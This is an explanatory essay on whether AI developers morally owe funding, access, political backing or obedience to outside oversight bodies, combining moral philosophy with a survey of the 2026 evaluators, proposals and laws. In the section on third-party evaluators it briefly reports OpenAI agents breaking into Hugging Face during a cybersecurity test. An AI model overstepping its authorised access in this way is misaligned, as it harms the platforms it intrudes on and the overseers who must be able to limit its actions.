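# Do AI developers owe support to external oversight institutions, beyond avoiding harm?

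## What could an AI developer owe beyond avoiding harm?

External oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that bodies outside an AI company check its work. Some of these bodies test models, some write safety standards, and some can stop a release. Developers (the companies that build advanced AI models) have to cooperate where the law requires it. What they ought to do for these bodies when no law requires anything is a moral question. Philosophers have worked on similar questions for decades, mostly when writing about poverty, human rights and multinational companies.

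Suppose a developer has finished a new model. Its staff spent months testing the model and fixing the faults they found, and they have good reason to believe that releasing it will expose nobody to undue risk. A young organisation then writes to say it wants to examine this model and those of the developer's rivals. To do this, the organisation needs money to hire engineers, deeper access than paying customers get, and public backing for a bill that would give its findings legal force. Does the developer have a moral obligation to provide any of this, even though it has no legal one?

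The leaders of AI companies are debating this question. In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded that every lab has the responsibility, incentive and ability to make its own models safe, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

### Three kinds of duty

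A negative duty is a duty not to do something, above all not to harm others or expose them to undue risk. In the example, the developer's negative duty concerns its own model. The company must not release a system that would help a stranger build a weapon, and it must not conceal a fault it knows about. If the testing was as good as the staff believe, the company seems to have met this duty.

Positive duties require their bearer to do something for others. One is the duty to institutionalise, which means helping to create, reform or sustain institutions that protect people from harm. If the developer has this duty, it must work towards an arrangement in which somebody competent examines every advanced model, including those it did not build. Another is the duty to aid, which means directly helping people who need it or bodies that protect them. Here the developer would give money, access,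 computing power or expertise to the organisation that wrote the letter.

A duty to institutionalise and a duty to aid can require the same payment. A grant that lets an evaluator finish one urgent test is aid, while yearly dues, under a rule that binds every developer, are part of an institution. Aid can stop once the urgent need has passed, but an institution needs upkeep in quiet years too. Fulfilling one duty does not fulfil the others, so a company that pays for many evaluators can still wrong people by releasing a dangerous model.

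### What it means to owe something

Stephanie Collins, in *Duties and Poverty*, a survey of who must do what about poverty, treats a duty as a presumptively decisive reason to act. Only extreme circumstances make it permissible to leave a duty undone, and even then the agent still owes an apology or amends. Collins sets legal duties aside. Other people's blame or the agent's own conscience can enforce a moral duty even when no court would.

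Many things a company might do for an outside evaluator would be good but not owed. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they deserve praise but nobody has grounds for complaint if they aren't done. People in the industry tend not to specify which kind of act they mean. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reported that Zuckerberg called engaging independent evaluators "industry best practice". That could mean that labs are obliged to engage them, or only that it is good when they do. The difference matters a great deal when money is short, because a lab can cut support it doesn't owe without wronging anyone.

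Duties can also be perfect or imperfect, a distinction that goes back to Immanuel Kant. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to lie to an evaluator about test results, settles what its bearer must do. An imperfect duty leaves its bearer some choice about when, how and for whom to act. Collins identifies three features of imperfect duties: they are never finished, no identifiable person has a right to their performance, and they allow latitude in how to carry them out.

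A duty to support outside oversight, if there is one, seems to have all three marks. No single payment completes it. The organisation in the example is not entitled to the money, because the developer might reasonably prefer another evaluator or lend engineers instead. This latitude is easy to abuse. A developer that turns away every evaluator for years, each time for a plausible reason, has failed in an imperfect duty, even though an outsider could not say which refusal was wrong.

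A vague duty is not necessarily a weak one, though. Elizabeth Ashford, in *An Analysis of The Nature of The Duties*, separates four features that philosophers have attributed to perfect duties of justice: their function, their directedness (they are owed to somebody), the right of others to enforce them, and their specificity. Ashford argues that large-scale, systemic violations of human rights can create duties that lack only specificity. The remedy is to work out a scheme that specifies, allocates and enforces those duties. Ashford is writing about human rights, not AI, but if the argument extends to AI, people whom advanced AI puts at risk might already have a claim to protection, even before anyone has worked out which company must pay what. A levy with a fixed rate would then turn a general duty to support oversight into a specific sum due on a specific date.

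### Shue's three duties

Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about human rights and American foreign policy, strongly influenced the idea that people can owe one another institutions as well as good behaviour. Shue, an American philosopher, defended rights to security, subsistence and liberty as basic, meaning that nobody can enjoy any other right without them. He opposed the way many politicians and philosophers ranked rights. They put the right not to be tortured above the right to food because, they argued, the first only requires others to refrain from doing something, while the second requires them to provide something.

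Shue thought this drew the line in the wrong place. In the chapter "Correlative Duties", Shue argued that each basic right brings with it three duties, some negative and some positive:

1. to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to;
2. to protect them from deprivation by others;
3. to aid those who have been deprived.

The duty to protect has two parts. One is enforcement, which means making people keep the duty to avoid depriving. The other is design: building institutions that do not create strong incentives to break that duty. The duty to institutionalise descends from this point about design. (Shue also divided the duty to aid, according to whether the person in need is someone's special responsibility, as a child is to its parents, or a victim of other people's failures, or a victim of a natural disaster.)

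Shue used the example of an isolated village to show why enforcement would not be enough. The village's most prosperous peasant, who is not rich, grows a quarter of the beans on the local market and is the only person who hires labourers. A company offers him labour-saving machinery and a contract to grow flowers for export, and he accepts. The price of beans soars, wages fall, and the poorest families can no longer buy enough to eat. The contract caused the malnutrition, but neither the peasant nor the businessman intended it, and neither is obviously to blame, so the police would have nobody to arrest. The village lacks an arrangement that stops ordinary contracts from having this effect. Shue held that a great deal of real deprivation is similarly caused more by a system than by any wrongdoer.

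Shue did not write about AI developers, so applying the scheme to them is an extrapolation, though not a hard one. A developer avoids depriving people of security when it holds back a dangerous model. Enforcement would mean inspections, and penalties for developers that release such models anyway. Design concerns competition between companies. If a developer that tests for three extra months loses its customers to a rival that skips the tests, every developer has a strong incentive to test less, even if decent people run it. A rule that binds all developers would weaken that incentive.

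None of this yet shows that the developer must help build the institution, because the duties on Shue's list still have to be divided among agents. Collins reports a common view that duties corresponding to human rights fall first on states, and that other agents have back-up duties when states fail to act. A developer could therefore accept every duty on Shue's list and reply that designing the institution is the legislature's job. Shue's later work adds two reasons for having institutions, which are that they are more efficient and that they give individual duty-bearers some respite. Both reasons are relevant to how much of the work a private company should take on.

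### Why the line between harming and helping is blurred

The developer could most easily answer the letter by saying that it has harmed nobody and that anything more would be charity. This reply depends heavily on the distinction between negative and positive duties, which is less clear than the definitions suggest.

Collins notes that negative duties (to avoid harm) and positive duties (to help) can both be exceedingly demanding, since refraining from a harmful action may mean giving up a great deal. A developer that accepts only negative duties must still pay testers, guard its models against theft and sometimes delay releasing a finished product. Meta, for example, delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, according to Zuckerberg.

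Protecting any right also takes money. Shue used this point to argue against ranking rights, and the Center for Economic and Social Rights repeats it in *Legal Duties*, noting that free speech needs working courts, which the state has to pay for. Conversely, the right to food includes a negative duty, which a government violates when it blocks supplies to a group it dislikes.

*Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review of Shue's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that Shue had built other people's positive duties into the very definition of a right. On Shue's account, the reviewer complained, my right that you not murder me also obliges you to stop third parties from murdering me, and so everyone must defend everyone everywhere. The first part of this objection has some force. Securing a right takes courts, which cost money, but it does not follow that each person or company that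 respects the right must also help to pay for them. The second part is weaker, because a person can owe a share of the work of protection without owing all of it. The argument from cost therefore does not show that any developer has a positive duty, but it does remove one common reason for dismissing such duties, which is that negative duties are cheap and positive ones expensive.

A stricter version of the libertarian view denies that there are any general positive duties. Hugh LaFollette describes this version, which he rejects, in *Why Libertarianism Is Mistaken*. On this view, someone who promises to be the lifeguard at a neighbour's pool owes protection to the people in it, but without such a promise nobody has a positive duty to anyone. The developer would therefore owe the organisation access only if it had already promised to provide it.

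It is also hard to say what the negative duty requires. In *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties*, Ashford points to harms that arise from very complex causal chains involving a huge number of agents, hardly any of whom can be singled out as responsible for what happened to a given victim. In such cases, institutions can matter as much for specifying and allocating negative duties as for positive ones. Something similar may hold for AI, where several developers each add a little to a shared risk and each decides for itself how much risk is "undue".

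### How a company can owe anything

*Corporations and Human Rights Obligations* (2016), an article on transnational companies, argues that companies are moral agents if they meet three conditions. They need an internal decision structure, with lines of responsibility, procedures and policies. They need intentions, which the article understands as plans that people coordinate and fill in over time. And they need to be able to review what they have been doing and endorse it or change it. The article rejects the view, found in much writing on management and economics, that a corporation is a legal fiction that serves its investors. Some people will object on that view to asking what an AI developer owes, because a fiction cannot have duties.

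The article's main example is Walmart, whose Mexican subsidiary allegedly spent at least $24 million on bribes to get building permits. Senior executives stopped an internal investigation, and the company promoted the man whom media reports identified as the force behind the scheme. After journalists exposed this, Walmart enlarged its compliance staff by 30 per cent and required its subsidiaries to report possible corruption to headquarters. Because both the cover-up and the reform went through the company's own procedures, it makes sense to blame Walmart as well as particular managers. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that has a release process and a safety policy, and regularly revises both, would seem open to blame as a company.

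Agency of this kind does not make a company a person. A company has no free will and cannot find happiness or meaning in its projects, so on the article's account it can have duties concerning human rights without having human rights itself. Collins reaches a similar view of collective agents from their decision procedures, and concludes that a collective can owe something that none of its members could do alone. For example, a company can give outsiders access to an unreleased model, which no single engineer could do. The view that companies can bear duties remains contentious, as the article notes. But the dispute matters less than one might expect, because if companies cannot bear duties, we can ask the same question about the directors and executives who control the money and the models.

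An AI developer can be capable of having duties without having a duty to support external oversight. Collins names three relations that can ground a positive duty: contributing to somebody's predicament, benefiting from a wrong done to them, and being able to relieve a dire situation. Collins argues that profit-making companies stand in all three relations to poverty. Of the three, a developer's ability to help oversight is the clearest. It is much more debatable whether a developer that has tested carefully still contributes to the danger or profits from any wrong.

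### Five acts of support

"Supporting" an oversight body can mean at least five different things, and a developer might owe some of them and not others.

Creating a body means helping to set it up, for instance by drafting its rules, lending its first staff or backing a law that would establish it or give it powers. The political support in the example is a form of creation, and the duty behind it would be a duty to institutionalise. Funding means paying for the body's work. Depending on the terms, it may count as aid or as the upkeep of an institution. It also carries a risk of capture, in which an oversight body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees.

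Giving access means letting the oversight body examine models and internal test results, and perhaps interview employees. This takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy. A government or a foundation can replace a developer's funding, but nobody else can lawfully provide access to the developer's unreleased models, and even a well-funded evaluator can do very little without access.

Obeying an oversight body means acting on its decisions, including unwelcome ones such as an order to delay a release. A company can pay generously for oversight and still ignore everything the overseers conclude. A duty to obey presupposes that the body is competent and has some rightful authority, and a young organisation with a good cause may not yet meet both conditions.

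At a minimum, a developer could owe oversight institutions a duty not to obstruct them. Even someone who believes only in negative duties can accept much of this duty, which rules out, for example, threatening evaluators with baseless lawsuits or giving them misleading results. Honest opposition is still allowed, such as arguing in public against a badly drafted bill. But a developer obstructs an evaluator if it quietly provides a tamer version of the model than its customers will get, even if it also paid for the test.

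## What external oversight of AI exists, and what do developers do for it?

Several real organisations ask developers for much the same money, access and political backing as the imaginary young organisation does. Most have no legal power to make a developer cooperate. They differ in how much they can see, what they may publish, and whether a developer must act on their findings.

### Who examines AI developers

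A third-party evaluator is an organisation independent of a developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. Apollo Research, which started in London, tests whether models deceive the people who train and use them. Transluce, another Californian nonprofit, builds tools for understanding how models behave and why. An evaluator can publish its results, which can help or hurt the developer's reputation, but it cannot order anyone to fix a fault. Its agreement with the developer usually determines how closely it can examine the models or practices, and may also limit what it can publish.

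A review by METR gives some idea of what external oversight can do without the power to compel developers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR published an independent investigation of how the agents had worked together and what they seemed to be after. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) drew on this investigation, gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, and wrote that every frontier company (one that builds the most advanced models) should act as if the incident had happened to it. However, METR began its work after the attack and could not make OpenAI or anyone else change their practices.

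Auditing a company is broader than testing a model. An auditor checks whether a company does what it claims to do, which requires internal documents and conversations with staff as well as access to the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, campaigns for such audits but does not sell them. Its four proposed AI Assurance Levels grade an audit by how much confidence it can justify. The lowest is close to what evaluators already do, with limited tests and limited access. At the highest, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company were trying to deceive them, so that governments could rely on the result in a treaty. A scale like this is needed because "independently audited" can otherwise mean almost anything. AVERI also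 wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Governments also test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, where officials can draw on classified knowledge that a nonprofit lacks. The US does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK through its AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry. Both have depended on voluntary agreements with developers for early access, and neither licenses models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise and money to examine frontier systems properly. They may be right, although some of the companies concerned are planning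 their own body, which might take over part of the work.

Unlike these other bodies, regulators can demand information and punish developers that refuse. Few regulators have had these powers over frontier AI for long.

### Bodies that companies set up themselves

Technology companies have set up bodies to advise or check them before, with mixed results. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders who would advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The council could only give advice, and Google was free to end it at any time.

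Since 2020, Meta's Oversight Board has reviewed decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and it put $130 million into a trust so that it could not stop funding the board after an unwelcome ruling. The board's broader policy recommendations are not binding, and it has no say in whether Meta releases an AI model. A company can therefore bind itself to an outside body's decisions, at least on narrow matters where an unfavorable ruling does it little harm.

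Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share information about threats, agree on descriptions of good practice and have helped fund outside safety research. The forum has no inspectors and cannot stop a member from releasing a model. In 2026 several of these companies concluded that they needed something stronger than the forum.

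### The proposals and pledges of 2026

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow. Anthropic had until then supported state bills that mainly required transparency, but Amodei now thought this was no longer enough, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. His proposal would require qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep an unsafe aircraft design from flying. Congress had enacted no such law by December.

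Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a different proposal in July, for a standards body backed by the US government. It could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry sets up to write and enforce rules for its own members. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

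Amodei's September essay had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

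Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Amodei calls the outsiders "embedded evaluators" and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. This role goes well beyond testing a model before release, which happens months after many of the decisions that make the model dangerous or safe.

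Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that embedded evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The companies' progress since has been unequal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It is less clear what OpenAI has delivered. Reuters reported in October that both companies had been negotiating with outside reviewers over what they could publish, but neither those talks nor Altman's statement shows that OpenAI has embedded any evaluators.

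#### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

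Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted to build something with the government. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's report, explains why they changed course. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

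SAFA's planners gave it four main tasks. It would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide testing with CAISI, or who would have to join. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards might cover these companies once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers with little say in its standards. Another critic, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new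 body, which may not solve the problem.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also described SAFA as modelled on FINRA, but SAFA would have less authority. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. SAFA as planned would have no such law behind it, so a developer that disliked its standards could presumably stay out or leave.

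In early December 2026, it was uncertain whether SAFA had formally launched. Published accounts describe plans and possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached. So far, SAFA shows what the three companies were willing to consider but provides very little evidence of oversight.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the monitoring. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports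 and make sure that problems are fixed. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

Other companies attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the attendees. The accord carries no penalties, and no agency supervises it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, saw a giant loophole in the arrangement and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm could profit from stricter rules about who may call themselves an auditor, but that does not invalidate her question.

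Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is unusual for a president to say of an industry agreement and deserves to be taken seriously. Six companies have now promised to let an outsider assess their controls. Even a strict libertarian, who thinks positive duties arise only from promises, should accept that those six owe this much, if that view applies to companies. But the promise requires little, since a company could apparently keep it by hiring a lenient auditor to answer a narrow question, and it doesn't bind companies that didn't sign.

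Anthropic linked its agreement with METR to both the accord and Amodei's essay. It is hard to establish how far the other signatories have gone beyond any outside testing they already used. Basu (2026) described the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The essay also proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead its rivals to do the same, in what the essay calls a "Race to the Top". OpenAI's quick pledge in September is some evidence for this hope, although pledging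 similar access is easier than providing it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this "top" still woefully inadequate.

### What the law requires

The laws in force leave much to developers' discretion. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who raise certain safety concerns. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how much third-party evaluators helped assess it. A developer that used no evaluators would apparently have to disclose that, but the law does not require it to use any.

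New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Both laws rely on developers to describe their own practices, and both penalize developers who fail to do so or lie.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can ask for documents, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. It can also restrict or withdraw a model and fine a company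 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Unlike with METR or CAISI, a company that refuses access to the Commission's AI Office risks a penalty.

A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. The code's chapter on safety and security calls for independent external evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, for instance where a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. If there are too few qualified evaluators, developers are excused from using one just when outside scrutiny is scarce, and they are among the few who could ease the shortage.

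The United States has no comparable federal law. The closest is a bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and several colleagues from both parties proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its requirements, which increase with the developer's size, include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

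The FRONTIER Act has not become law. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the bill, was reportedly rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, so it is far from certain that he would sign the bill.

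An American developer can therefore comply with all of this and still decide for itself, in most cases, whether an outsider sees its models before release. A moral duty to support oversight would matter most where developers have this discretion. The discretion may not last, and if Congress removes it, courts will be able to enforce some of what developers now do voluntarily.

### What developers give, and what they hold back

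Developers have done a fair amount to create oversight bodies, both directly and through political support. The Frontier Model Forum exists, and SAFA may soon. Anthropic backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a further bill in Illinois, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI has called on the US government to set safety standards and establish a regulator. Because creating a body is the easiest kind of support to announce, there is reason to ask what the body has done before giving its founders much credit.

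The largest planned funding is for embedded evaluation. Anthropic announced in September that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). This is weaker than a commitment, and much of the money may stay inside the two companies. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, a problem that affects every evaluator's independence.

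Developers moved furthest on access in 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

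Most other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. The right to publish arguably matters as much as the access, because an evaluator that can't publish informs only the developer, as additional staff could, however much it sees.

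None of the pledges of 2026 gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a release. METR can report that Anthropic has broken a commitment, but Anthropic's management then decides what to do about it. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. SAFA might eventually make rules that bind its members, but it would first need members and a means of enforcement. So far, the outside bodies that developers have to obey on model safety are mostly governments. Amodei, at least, has asked for a government agency with the power to block Anthropic's models.

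It is harder to judge whether developers have obstructed oversight. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since a description of how a company trains its models could help a competitor or a thief, but an evaluator may need the same description to explain a risk. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. The day before the agreement became public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A company can accept all of these conditions and still withhold the secret itself, so one that refuses them needs a reason other than protecting trade secrets.

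## Why might a developer's duties end with its own conduct?

A developer could claim to have done everything it owes if it tests its models carefully, obeys the law and obstructs nobody. On this view, it might still give evaluators money or access, but as a favour it can withdraw at any time. Economists, philosophers and diplomats have defended versions of this view, mostly with other industries in mind.

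One reason to limit a developer's duties to its own conduct is that negative duties are definite. A company can refrain from endangering anyone, but it cannot support every organisation that might make AI safer, and no single payment would fulfil a duty to provide support. Negative duties are also easier to enforce. A court can establish that a company released a model with a fault its own engineers had documented, but it would struggle to establish that the company had done too little for outside scrutiny in general. The difference is one of degree, since someone also has to decide which risks are "undue". Still, it seems unfair to blame a company for failing to meet a standard that nobody has stated.

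### Other people's money

The best-known argument for the limited view is the economist Milton Friedman's. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much profit as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In Friedman's view, an executive who spends more on a social cause than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. The money comes from shareholders if profits fall, from customers if prices rise, and from workers if wages drop.

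Friedman compared an executive's spending of company money on social causes to taxation. The executive decides whom to tax, how much to take and what to spend it on, without the elections, courts and legislatures that constrain a government. If a developer raises its subscription prices by 1 per cent to fund evaluators, its customers pay a levy that nobody voted for, and its chief executive chooses which dangers the money is spent on studying. On this view, protecting the public is the state's job, and a company has no authority to take it over.

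Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who say this want to get by undemocratic means what they failed to persuade a majority to support. His answer is uncomfortable for anyone who, like Amodei, finds political institutions very slow.

He also doubted that executives would spend the money well. They are presumably experts in running their own companies, but being chosen for that job doesn't make them experts on inflation, or able to work out their "appropriate share" of the cost of fighting it. Similarly, an AI developer knows its own models better than anyone else, but its staff may know little about designing a regulator. This is a fair reason for developers to be modest about creating oversight bodies. It is a much weaker reason to refuse evaluators access, because they want the developer's help with its own models,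 which it knows best.

Friedman himself stated limits to this argument. Business must avoid "deception or fraud", so the doctrine does not excuse a developer that misleads an evaluator. Owners may also set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Investors who bought shares on those terms have little basis for calling spending on that purpose theft. Friedman also had no objection to good works that pay for themselves, although he disliked hearing them called social responsibility. A developer that funds evaluators because an accident at a rival would hurt the whole industry is serving its shareholders, and can stop if the funding no longer benefits them.

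The argument also depends on the assumption that the owners owe nothing. If people who profit from a dangerous technology owe the public some protection against it, a manager who pays for that protection is using the owners' money to meet their obligation, just as when the manager pays the company's rent. Friedman accepted that individuals can have responsibilities to their city or country. His argument therefore restricts what managers may do on their own initiative, but it can't show that the owners have no duty to support oversight.

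### States protect, companies respect

The United Nations reached a similar division of duties through a different process. An early UN draft would have given companies the same range of human rights duties as states. Businesses and campaigners fought over it, few governments supported it, and the Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it. The UN then appointed the political scientist John Ruggie to start again. In *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, Ruggie (2011) held that states must protect people against abuses by others, including companies, whereas companies should respect human rights. Companies do this by not infringing those rights and by addressing any harm in which they are involved. Victims also need access to a remedy. The principles create no new legal obligations, though Ruggie expected companies to follow them even where national law requires less.

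Ruggie's reason for not giving companies the duties of states resembles Friedman's. In an earlier report, quoted in Hsieh's *Do Corporations Have Human Rights Obligations?*, Ruggie called companies "specialized economic organs, not democratic public interest institutions".

Respect, in Ruggie's sense, requires a company to do more than leave people alone. It should carry out what he called due diligence: assess the harm it might do, act on the findings, track whether the action worked, and tell outsiders about it. It should start as early as possible and repeat the assessment before major decisions such as a product launch. If it can't deal with every danger at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) applies this standard to technology companies and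 concludes that good intentions are not enough and that developers have to make an informed effort to understand what a new technology will do to people's rights.

Due diligence comes close to requiring AI developers to seek outside review. Ruggie wanted companies to draw on "internal and/or independent external" expertise, so a developer could apparently rely on its own staff. He also wanted companies whose work poses severe risks to report formally on how they handle them, but said only that independent verification "can strengthen" such a report. He thought the case for independent advice grew stronger as situations became more complex. Releasing a frontier model is complex enough that a developer that never consults an outsider would need a good explanation.

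The principles also extend somewhat beyond a company's own conduct. A company should use whatever leverage it has over business partners whose abuses are directly linked to its products or services, and if it has too little, it should consider ending the relationship. A cloud provider might therefore have to press a reckless AI developer that rents its computers to change its behaviour. A developer would not have to act against a reckless competitor with which it has no dealings. The young organisation that wanted to examine every developer's models could cite Ruggie's principles when asking this developer for a hearing about its own model, but not when asking for help with other developers' models.

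Some philosophers think companies owe more than this. *Human rights and positive corporate duties* argues that Ruggie overlooked how companies and governments affect each other, and that companies may have a duty to press governments to do their part. Ruggie himself said that companies should not undermine a state's ability to meet its own obligations. A developer seems to violate even this modest requirement if it hides evidence of danger from legislators while telling the public that safety is the legislators' job.

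### Donaldson's two classes of duty

Thomas Donaldson, an American business ethicist, had already proposed somewhat broader duties for companies. In *The Ethics of International Business* (1989), he took up Shue's three duties (to avoid depriving, to protect and to aid) and considered which of them multinational companies have. As Enderle (2015) explains in *'Business and Human Rights' from Donaldson to Ruggie*, Donaldson held that companies must avoid depriving people of any right and must help to protect some rights, but generally need not aid the deprived.

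Donaldson wrote in *The Perils of Multinationals' Largess* (1994) that corporate duties should fall "only in two classes" unless circumstances are "exceptional". A lecturer's summary, *Thomas Donaldson, Rights in the Global Market (1990)*, omits any such exception and states that companies never have the duty to aid. The reason it gives is that a corporation's economic mission makes it a narrower moral actor than a government or a person. On this view, a government that leaves its citizens hungry after a disaster violates their rights, but a company that doesn't send food does not.

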